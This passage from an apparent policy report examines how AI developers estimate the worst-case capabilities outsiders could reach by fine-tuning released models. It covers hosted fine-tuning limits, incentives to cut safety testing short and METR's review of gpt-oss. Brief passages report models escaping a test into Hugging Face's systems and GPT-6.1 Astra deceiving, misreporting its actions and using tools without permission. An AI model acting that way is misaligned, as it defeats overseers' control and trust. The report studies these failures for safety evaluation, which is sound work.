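The first row uses the verifier example, in which 200 times the compute corresponded to a gain of 20 points. On that scale, three times the compute corresponds to about 4 points. The last two rows spread the total rise over the nearly four years of data.

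Measuring r on fixed weights would be better. A developer could take a model it released two years ago, apply today's best fine-tuning methods and tools, and divide the gain by 24 months. Repeating this for several old models would show how much r varies. The developer should use models that it made a serious effort to fine-tune at the time, because otherwise the gain would include improvements it could have made then.

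Assuming that scores rise by a constant number of points a month is an approximation, because they often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near zero, faster in the middle and slowly again near the maximum. Going from 10% to 18% takes about twice as large a change in log-odds as going from 50% to 58%. If techniques improve log-odds at a steady rate, an 8-point margin lasts about twice as long for a model that starts at 10% as for one that starts at 50%.

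In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR resampled its data to get a range of growth rates, and moved the starting date back by 60 days in case OpenAI had similar models internally before release. Using the high end of the range, it projected that this task length would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered even 20 hours too low to pose the AI takeover risks it was studying, but its assessment did not cover misuse.

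METR was forecasting new models, not improvements to a released one, but a developer could state an expiry date in the same form, with a worst-case figure, an end date and the conditions under which the forecast holds. The developer would also need a test that measures reliably above the threshold. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Those tasks could not reliably distinguish a model at 18 hours from one at 22, although the two fall on either side of the 20-hour mark.

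### Abrupt advances

METR assumed in its forecast that no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute would break the trend. The first reasoning models show why a forecast needs that condition. Developers used reinforcement learning to train existing base models to reason at length before answering. According to *How Well Does RL Scale?*, this added only about 1% to the total cost of training. The models improved noticeably even when they reasoned for no longer than before. They could also benefit from reasoning for about 30 times as long, which improved the results much more.

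People could then pass some of this skill on to other models with little training. As described earlier, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples brought one model's reasoning up to the level of o1-preview. A developer that had based its expiry date on the slower progress of previous years could have lost its margin within weeks of such a technique becoming public.

An average rate of improvement hides the risk of a sudden jump. Suppose a model's best available score rises by an average of 12 points a year. If the gains arrive steadily, an 8-point margin lasts 8 months. If they arrive as 12-point jumps at random times, on average once a year, the margin has a 28% chance of being gone within 4 months and a 49% chance within 8.

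Widening the margin from 8 points to 11 would add three months if progress is steady but nothing if it comes in jumps, because a single jump would still exceed the margin. A margin of 13 points would cover the first jump, and the chance of two within 8 months is about 14%. The developer therefore has to estimate the largest likely jump as well as the average rate, but there have been too few large jumps to estimate their size well.

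Some breakthroughs will not help existing weights, because they require a different architecture or a new pre-training run. Davidson and colleagues also found that many techniques start to work only once a model is large enough, so an advance that greatly improves a large model may not help a small released one. Developers therefore have more reason to allow for large capability gains in their strongest models, whose margins are usually the narrowest.

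## How hosted fine-tuning services limit outside gains

Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can run only the kinds of training that the host sells, so a new technique doesn't help them if the host doesn't offer it. The upper-bound claim is strongest when such a service is the only way for outsiders to train the model, because the developer can run all the same kinds of training and many more.

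In the earlier notation, let A_a(t) be the set of fine-tuning efforts that actor a could make on date t with full access to the weights, and let H(t) be the set that the host allows on that date. The best score open to the actor is then

M_a(t) = max S(E), over all E in both A_a(t) and H(t).

The best score outsiders can get through a hosted fine-tuning service can fall, unlike the best score with downloaded weights, because the host can remove a model, a training method or a customer.

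### The models on offer

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it excluded any that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only the GPT-4.1 family, from April 2025, and the smallest of the three models has already shut down. The other two will shut down on 14 January, along with every version customers have tuned.

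OpenAI no longer offers reinforcement learning through its fine-tuning service. Customers in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* noted that o4-mini was the only model they could train that way, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of o4-mini.

Google is still adding models to its tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for November 2026 announce supervised tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash. That month, Google also made the newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen available in CodeMender, its tool for finding and fixing software flaws. For reinforcement learning, Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists only Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite.

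Amazon Bedrock rents out models from Amazon and other companies. According to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, is the only Claude model that customers can fine-tune there.

| Service | Language models that customers can tune | Main methods | Where the tuned model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for existing customers | Supervised | OpenAI's servers |
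| Google, for Gemini | 3.8 Flash; 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Supervised for the first, reinforcement learning for the other two | Google's servers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku, several Llama models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B | Supervised or reinforcement learning, depending on the model | Amazon's servers |
| Tinker | Inkling and other open-weight models | Any that the customer can program, using adapters | Anywhere, because customers can download the weights |

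OpenAI's and Amazon's lists of models that customers can fine-tune include none of the leading closed models. Customers who can't tune a model can improve its results only through prompts and tools, while the developer can also retrain it. The developer still has to test prompts and tools thoroughly, because a good prompt sometimes beats fine-tuning, as Che and colleagues found.

### Methods, data and length of training

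Hosts also limit how customers can train the available models. For preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, OpenAI lets customers set four numbers, including the batch size and the number of passes through the data. Google offers reinforcement learning with graders that customers write, but it trains only an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged.

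Small adapters probably do more to limit the new skills customers can teach a model than to stop them from removing its refusals. Donoway and colleagues found that teaching a skill takes far more capacity than bringing out one the model already has. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google Cloud allowed adapter sizes of up to 8, half the size in the earlier example of a low-rank correction. Supervised tuning of Gemini also doesn't cover the reasoning the model does before it answers, so customers can't use it to teach a long chain of reasoning from examples. Training that reasoning requires reinforcement learning, which Google offers on fewer models.

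Hosted services set generous limits on the amount of training data. AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* sets a maximum of 20,000 prompts, about 76 times as many as the 264 hacking challenges OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Google allowed up to 10 million text examples for Gemini 2.5. Few people could assemble that many good examples of a dangerous task, so these limits barely constrain an attacker. The host controls the training method, but the customer chooses the data, and a customer with better data than the developer might beat the developer's score even with a weaker method.

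Customers can also train beyond the length limit of a single job, because both OpenAI and Google Cloud let them start a new job from a model they have already tuned. Quotas on simultaneous jobs restrict a customer's search for good settings more. Google guarantees each project only one tuning job at a time by default, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, and customers have to ask for more. The 168 runs in the earlier plan for an effort curve would take 42 days if each took six hours and they ran one after another. Someone with the weights and enough chips could run them all on the same day.

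### Checks on the data, the tuned model and the customer

Hosts can refuse to train on harmful examples. On its Azure cloud service, Microsoft automatically scans the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It also tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can use it.

OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, such as violence, self-harm and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if it fails too often in any of them. These tests check for harmful content but do not measure how well the model finds software flaws or troubleshoots laboratory work, so a pass does not show that the model is below a danger threshold. The developer needs capability tests like the ones it ran before release to show that.

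OpenAI, Google and Amazon run the tuned models on their own servers, so they can also put filters between the model and its user. Fine-tuning can't remove these filters, because they are separate from the model. *TamperBench* points out that defences that act during or after fine-tuning work only if a provider controls the process, which nobody does once the weights are public.

Checks on who the customer is seem lighter. In *Allowlist request*, a post on a Google forum, Dev_Team1 asked for early access to tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It gave a project name, region and billing status, and said it wanted the model for live interviews. A reply suggested contacting a sales representative. Such details tie each attempt to a paying account, which may deter some criminals, but they are little evidence of what a customer intends to do.

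Hosts can monitor what customers do, but they may not be obliged to. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company the right, "but not the obligation", to monitor how people use Tinker. It can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides the customer's activity is a security risk. The terms also say the company keeps customers' content only as long as needed to provide the service and comply with the law. If the company later learns to recognise a new kind of misuse, it may no longer have the old training data to check.

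Improvements one customer makes to a closed model also spread less easily than improvements to a downloadable one, because the customer has no weights to post. A customer who tunes Gemini, for example, gets a model that stays on Google's servers. The customer could sell access to it or share the training data, but Google could still withdraw the model.

### Rented training for open-weight models

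Many companies also rent out computers and software for training open-weight models. Restrictions on these services are weak evidence for an upper bound, because a customer the host turns away can download the same model and train it elsewhere.

Tinker gives its customers far more freedom than fine-tuning services for closed models do. Customers write the training procedure on an ordinary computer, and Thinking Machines Lab runs it on its own chips. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, the service supports models from one billion to more than a trillion parameters. It trains only low-rank adapters, but customers can download the trained weights and run them wherever they like. In spring 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup* listed gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and several base models, including the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1.

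Amazon and Google sell similar training. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) adds the larger gpt-oss-120b on another Amazon service. Amazon therefore sells reinforcement learning for OpenAI's open models even though OpenAI has stopped letting customers use it on its closed ones. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* also lists full fine-tuning for Llama 3.3 70B.

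Services like these can raise M_a(t) because less capable outsiders can now rent the chips and much of the software they lack. A developer testing an open-weight model should therefore include outsiders who have good data but have never run a training cluster.

The host's controls still help because it might notice a dangerous project before the customer downloads the result. After that, it can rely only on its contract. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids people to remove the model's safeguards or use the company's published weights for weapons that could cause mass casualties. A company with a reputation to protect may obey, but a terrorist has little reason to. Thinking Machines Lab keeps firmer control of its proprietary models, which users may not fine-tune or download under the terms for its research interface.

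### When the host relaxes its terms

A host can add models, methods and customers after the developer has finished its evaluation. InfoQ (2025) reported that Tinker was in private beta in October 2025 and that researchers had to request access. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by 12 December it was generally available and had added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. In July 2026, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that customers could also tune Inkling.

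Closed models follow the same pattern. In spring 2026, Google did not yet offer tuning for any of its Gemini 3.x models, and a customer posted on a Google forum to ask *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. By November, customers could tune Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Suppose a developer tests its model using only the fine-tuning its service sells, which is supervised training with small adapters. The model scores 52 on a test where the danger threshold is 70. A year later the service adds reinforcement learning, and a customer with good data reaches 63. That is 11 points above the developer's supposed upper bound, even though nobody has invented a new method. If the developer had used its full range of methods in the first test and reached 66, the customer's score would still have been below the bound.

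The developer can therefore test the service as customers see it, which is cheaper, or test the model without the service's limits. Results from the cheaper test go out of date whenever the service adds a stronger model, a new method or larger adapters, or drops one of its checks. Results from the unrestricted test last longer, but the developer would still need to repeat that test for a new model or a method it had not tried. Admitting many more customers is also a reason to test again, because they may bring better data.

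### Imperfect screening, displaced customers and theft

*TamperBench* points out that screening doesn't catch every harmful training job, so a developer shouldn't assume that customers will get only the training its rules permit. The developer can allow for this by measuring what its service would produce with screening turned off.

Another objection is that controls on one model may send people to another. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that closed models are also vulnerable wherever their developers sell fine-tuning, and that restrictions without a supervised alternative can push people towards systems nobody monitors. The first point is less pressing for OpenAI's newest models, which customers can't fine-tune. The second is still a concern, because someone who loses access to GPT-4.1 can rent training for Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's claim about its own model would still be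 true, but that person might end up with a more dangerous model.

Someone who steals the model faces none of these restrictions, so an evaluation that covers only customers of the hosted service doesn't show what a thief could get from it. If the developer considers theft a realistic risk, it needs either an unrestricted test with a suitable margin or good evidence that its security will prevent theft.

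| Premise of the upper-bound claim | Hosted tuning of a closed model | Published weights, including rented training | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data, training or search would add little | More plausible, though customers bring their own data | Needs evidence of saturation | Needs evidence of saturation |
| The developer tuned the right checkpoint | Holds if it tuned the version on offer | Holds if it tuned the strongest published version | May fail if the thief takes an unpublished version |
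| One team can match all the outside attempts | Plausible, because customers have fewer methods and can't share weights | Doubtful for a popular model | Depends on the thief, and doubtful if the weights leak |
| The result outlasts new techniques | Holds while the host keeps new methods out | Weakens with time | Weakens with time |

### Withdrawing access after a bad result

Supporters of hosted access can accept these objections and reply that the developer can still correct its mistakes. If a repeat test shows a score too close to the threshold, the developer can stop new training and switch off the models customers have already tuned.

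When OpenAI retires a model, any tuned versions of it shut down too. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but it reserves the right to move faster for safety reasons.

A developer that offers fine-tuning through another company's cloud has less direct control over the tuned models. If Anthropic became worried about tuned versions of Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock, it would probably need Amazon's help to find and disable them. Even a developer that runs its own service has to notice a problem before it can act. It also can't take back answers that a customer has already saved. The customer could use those answers to train an open model, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did.

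## Reasons a developer may stop early

A company can restrict or withhold a dangerous model only if it finds out that the model is dangerous, and the company itself usually decides how hard to look. It has reason to stop early because the search costs money and, if the search succeeds, the company has to add safeguards, delay the release or cancel it.

### What another week of fine-tuning is worth

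A developer reports the best score from all its fine-tuning runs, so another run can raise that score but never lower it. If the developer's policy allows a release whenever the best score is below the danger threshold, further fine-tuning of a model that has already passed can delay or block its release but can't make approval easier.

Let p be the chance that another week produces a score above the threshold, and let L be what the developer would then lose by adding safeguards or cancelling the release. Let h be what the developer itself would expect to pay, in fines, lawsuits and lost business, if it released the dangerous model unknowingly. If the week costs c, continuing is worthwhile for the developer only if

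p × (h − L) > c.

Suppose that p is 2%, the week's delay costs $5 million, L is $200 million and h is $100 million. The developer would expect to lose $7 million by continuing. But if the release would do $2 billion of harm, most of it to other people, society's expected gain from the same week would be $31 million. If the developer expected to pay for more of the harm, so that h was $600 million, it would expect to gain $3 million by continuing.

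A developer usually loses more by finding a dangerous skill in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. It can add filters and monitoring to a hosted model and still sell it, but the same finding may stop an open-weight release. The developer therefore has the most reason to stop looking when it tests an open-weight model, which it can't recall after release.

This assumes the people approving the release accept any score below the threshold. If they also asked for an effort curve that had levelled off, another week of fine-tuning could help the developer get approval.

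### Stopping early without intending to

A developer could deliberately weaken its test, for instance by leaving out a training method it knows works. It could also get the same low score without trying to hide anything.

Managers may set a release date before anyone knows how long the search will take. For example, when OpenAI asked METR to review its gpt-oss study, OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days.

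Specialists and good test material are also scarce. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, information about thirty would cost $1.5 million to $3 million. Training a model on it would also take chips that the developer might otherwise use to improve its next product.

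A team may also check alarming results more closely than reassuring ones. Suppose a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, so half of all measurements fall below it by chance. The team accepts any score below the threshold, but when a score is above it, the team suspects an error and tests again with fresh questions, running up to three tests in total. It will end up with a reassuring score 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The team may think it is being careful, since leaked answers can cause a high score.

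More money would help with scarce specialists and chips, but it wouldn't stop a team from checking only the results it dislikes.

### What developers promised and what they published

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed developers' public commitments and test reports in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025). He found that only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions, which are copies of a model specially trained to show how capable someone could make it at a dangerous task. He could not tell from OpenAI's public reports whether it was keeping this commitment. He wanted every leading developer to run such tests, or to make intermediate improvements if it was unwilling or unable to run them.

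His evidence comes from what companies published, so it can't distinguish a company that kept its results private from one that never ran these tests. Daniel, a commenter on the post who had worked on early dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled telling colleagues that the effort would be worse than useless without fine-tuning. They agreed but decided to start with weaker methods, and almost three years later fine-tuning was still not the norm. According to another comment, companies sometimes already have specialised versions for internal use and don't seem to test those either. Cost is a poor explanation for that omission, because the company has already paid for the training.

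The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's tests, that the company had sharply cut its testing time (article reproduced in Goldbach, 2025, *Need Longer AI Testing Time*). Outside testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, while some had less than a week with o3. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, so a one-week test might have missed them.

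According to the same article, OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model in its tests for misuse. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the safety report for o3-mini gave a biological task result for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, but none for fine-tuned versions of newer models. People familiar with such tests told the newspaper that the tests were expensive because they required outside experts, special datasets, engineers and computing power.

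OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster, that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning, and that its own methods were the best it could manage. Automation can reduce the time needed to run a set of standard questions without making the testing less thorough, but it explains less well why OpenAI left newer models out of the fine-tuning tests. Still, most of those who complained were anonymous, and they described haste and competition, not deliberate sabotage.

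Four months later, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did much of what Adler had asked for by fine-tuning gpt-oss for biology and hacking. This is good evidence that OpenAI followed through for one model, but that model is a special case because OpenAI was about to publish its weights and could not rely on safeguards around it.

The pressure to release quickly has not eased. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, followed by GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and was planning GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. A fast schedule leaves less time to extend a search whose results are still improving, though it does not prove that the tests were shallow, since a company can test several models at once and reuse its datasets. Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that developers were giving them days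 with a new model instead of the weeks they once had.

### Reasons to look harder

Developers also have commercial reasons to find out everything a model can do. A company that leaves ability unused is selling a worse product than it could. In cybersecurity, a high score can even help sell the model. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI described Astra as "state-of-the-art" in the field. Hardly any customer wants a model that is good at planning a biological attack, so the commercial incentive is weaker there, though it may still have some effect because companies pay for models that can troubleshoot laboratory work.

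Missing a danger can also be expensive, because a developer whose model contributed to a disaster would probably face lawsuits and lose customers, and regulators could punish it for breaking its own safety policy. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May that describes how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Such rules raise h in the formula. They probably discourage deliberately weakening a test more than running too short a test and describing it accurately, because the first would put a company in a worse legal position.

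OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence that a developer will pursue an unwelcome capability result. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it was slowing the work. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The capability result was only part of the reason, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites the recent incident in which the company's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems.

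OpenAI then ran more evaluations. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had kept testing even though the result was likely to be bad news, so developers do not always stop as soon as they can.

This case is limited evidence about open-weight releases for two reasons. First, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that same month, so the finding led to safeguards and some delay but did not stop the launch. Second, the extra testing followed an alarming result, while the worry about early stopping concerns models whose first results are reassuring and give the developer no reason to look further.

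### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the model had got worse on two important tests, one of whether it described its own actions accurately and one of whether it stayed within the authority the user had given it. On the second, it had sometimes tried to use outside tools without permission.

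The decision probably put OpenAI at a disadvantage. OpenAI had expected the model to handle long tasks with less human help, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day. This is evidence that OpenAI will act on a bad internal result even when competitors are moving ahead.

The failed tests concerned alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend, so they are weak evidence of how thoroughly OpenAI looks for dangerous capabilities. Testers can show that a model deceives people by catching it doing so several times. To show that no outsider could train a model to help with an attack, they have to search through training data, methods and settings without finding any that work. A developer could be good at the first task and still stop the second too early.

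OpenAI also had a commercial reason to find and fix the problem, because customers would soon notice an assistant that misreports its work or opens applications without permission. It had less commercial reason to check whether someone could retrain the model to design a pathogen, because customers would probably never notice. OpenAI withheld the new Astra model over its behaviour, not because of the capability threshold. It had already placed the previous Astra model at its Critical level in cybersecurity.

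### Setting the budget and stopping rule in advance

Before it sees any scores, a developer can decide how much fine-tuning to do. The plan would fix the staff, computing power, data and methods, and state when the team may stop. For example, the team might have to spend six weeks and 20,000 chip-hours, then continue until two doublings of the data in a row had each raised the score by less than one point. If the money ran out first, the developer would have to record the work as unfinished and allow a wider margin for outsiders getting better results.

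A poorly designed stopping rule can also end the search too soon. On the 500-question test described earlier, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points if each score comes from a fresh set of questions. If doubling the data truly adds two points, the measured gain will fall below one point about 37% of the time. Requiring two small gains in a row before stopping makes this mistake much less likely.

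Putting the six weeks into the release schedule also removes part of the incentive to stop. Finishing in week three no longer brings the launch forward, so c falls to zero for the remaining weeks. In the earlier example, though, the developer would still expect to lose $2 million from each extra week, because it might find something. The plan therefore has to bind the managers who want to release the model. For example, the developer could let only the board approve a shorter search and publish any change with the score.

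A company can still choose a budget that is too small. In April 2025, Adler proposed in *Clear-Eyed AI* a "minimum testing period" for frontier models. Every developer would have to wait equally long, so none would fall behind its rivals by testing carefully. But a minimum period doesn't require a minimum effort, so a company could comply by assigning one junior engineer to the testing for a month.

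Testing can also begin earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends earlier tests and better forecasts of capability instead of more testing just before release, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still using it internally. Starting earlier would also reduce deadline pressure, because a team could build its datasets and find good settings on an intermediate checkpoint, then spend the final weeks repeating the best runs on the release version. It would still need some new searches on that version, since the best settings may have changed.

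### Separate teams and outside testers

A team that isn't responsible for the release date has less reason to stop early. It needs its own chips and staff, because a product team that controlled them could end the search by taking them away. The developer could also pay a second team for each point it scores above the first, so that at least one group has a reason to keep looking.

It can be hard to judge from outside how independent such teams are. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026, but OpenAI denied this. As *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains, nobody disputes that separate senior staff now lead the work on biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI said that they and the lead for AI self-improvement report to Jain, the head of safety. This may protect them from product managers,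 but it does not determine who controls their computing budget or who can extend a search past a launch date.

Outside testers don't profit directly from the release, but they may depend on the company for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Testers often share a single, capped connection to the model. That may be enough to ask the model questions, but not to test the upper-bound claim, because the testers can't retrain the model. They would need to fine-tune a version without refusals and have enough computing power to run their own search for good settings.

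A public body could provide that computing power and choose the testers, so that they would not lose their next contract over an unwelcome result. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backs part of this idea, calling for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. Whether evaluators would also have the right to train the model matters a great deal for open weights, since anyone who downloads them will have that right from the first day.

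## What counts as enough effort and what outsiders can check

An outside evaluator with the right to retrain a model still has to decide how much retraining is enough, and so does the developer. Laws and company policies specify which attackers developers have to match, but they contain almost no figures for the data, computing power or time this takes.

### Rules that name the attacker but not the amount

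The most detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter dates from July 2025. The code sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and at least match what the relevant attackers could do. The code lists fine-tuning only as one example of elicitation, alongside prompting, tools and extra computing at test time. But anyone can fine-tune published weights, so a developer that tested an open-weight model with prompts alone would not have matched its attackers.

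The code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice. A developer therefore can't defend a light test by showing that most rivals do no more. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have each reported fine-tuning an open-weight model before release to find its worst-case capabilities. The developer of a comparable model would now find it hard to argue that state-of-the-art testing doesn't include such fine-tuning.

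The requirements for resources are vaguer. The testing team must have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but the drafters gave no figure. For time, they gave the example of at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and test methods. That is about a month, and METR's rule of thumb is that a month of unsuccessful elicitation is moderately good evidence. Neither figure determines the amount of effort, because that also depends on the size of the team.

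The code's drafters were more precise about who might steal unpublished weights. They describe attackers outside government as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Developers would know what they have to match if they had a similar description of the people who might retrain a model. OpenAI showed that a developer can write such a description when it described a gpt-oss attacker with a seven-figure computing budget.

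Developers who sign the code must also leave a safety margin, but they choose its size. The margin has to allow for abilities the test missed, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and improvements after the test. Δ, the allowance for outsiders doing better, has to cover much the same things.

A developer may skip independent outside testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks it has already found acceptable. The comparison relies partly on lightweight benchmarks, so the new model could match the older one before fine-tuning and still gain much more from fine-tuning. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Publishing the new model's weights when the older one was available only through a hosted service would presumably count as one.

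The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

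California's SB-53 law, by contrast, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. What counts as a violation is still unclear. Neither the law nor the EU code sets a minimum amount of fine-tuning, so a developer that never promised a particular amount probably wouldn't violate its framework by doing very little.

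### What companies have promised

The same review, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 developers. One criterion was whether a developer explains why its elicitation would set an upper bound on what likely attackers could achieve, with details such as the computing power used for fine-tuning. Two others covered improvements after the initial training and how often the developer will repeat its tests.

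| Developer | Matching attackers' effort | Allowing for later improvements | Repeating tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The other five developers (xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere) scored zero on matching attackers' effort. OpenAI scored highest because it describes several elicitation methods in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft accept that they need to match realistic attackers but don't quantify the effort this requires. Microsoft comes close to giving its results an expiry date, because it promises to retest at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools.

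The reviewers graded written commitments, so a high score doesn't show that a company did what it committed to. The commitments also change; Anthropic published a third version of its policy in February 2026.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Steven Adler criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). Four months later, OpenAI published its adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss. If Adler read the framework correctly, OpenAI ran the most thorough published test of this kind without having promised to, and it could release its next open-weight model without such a test.

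The revised framework is also more cautious than the gpt-oss model card. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound. Sceptics take the same position, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's use of "upper-bound" in the model card. The release decision is consistent with the framework only if OpenAI left a large enough margin, and outsiders cannot check whether it did.

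OpenAI still bases its approach on the Preparedness Framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on the company's own research and on feedback from academics, industry bodies and governments. A holistic process can take in more evidence than a single score, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has followed it.

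Industry guidance leaves similar freedom in the choice of method. The Frontier Model Forum lists proper elicitation among the conditions for a valid assessment and recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it. It also accepts that any method may be equally valid if it rigorously connects the evidence to the conclusion about safety.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss study

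The gpt-oss study also had outside reviewers, and one of them, METR, published an account of what it could check. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. Its discussion of OpenAI's danger thresholds had mentioned differences between the published study and an earlier draft. METR removed that passage because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential, so readers know that the draft was different but not how.

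METR read that draft, along with a detailed description of the training data and tasks. It also read transcripts from o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI had first tried the method, and then questioned OpenAI's researchers at a meeting. The review covered the method and did not address whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

OpenAI also restricted what METR could recommend. Each recommendation had to improve elicitation or add a test, concern catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six.

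Two of METR's urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not yet beaten the expert baselines, so a model's result on it could strongly affect whether OpenAI classed the model as High. METR asked for further checks on the test. An earlier version turned out to overstate performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. METR also asked for training data that looked more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols into which o3 had inserted errors.

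Three more of the urgent recommendations made the study easier to interpret:

- METR asked OpenAI to state what computing power, expertise and data it assumed an attacker would have, and OpenAI added a description.
- It asked which failures came from refusals and which from lack of ability. OpenAI published results for a version with only its refusals removed.
- It asked for plots of how scores rose with more computing at test time in both biology and hacking. OpenAI provided one for a single evaluation.

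The last urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, meaning ones set before it saw the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. METR counted this recommendation as partly addressed.

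OpenAI says it adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, while METR's own tally comes to 8. The difference may be the recommendation on thresholds.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

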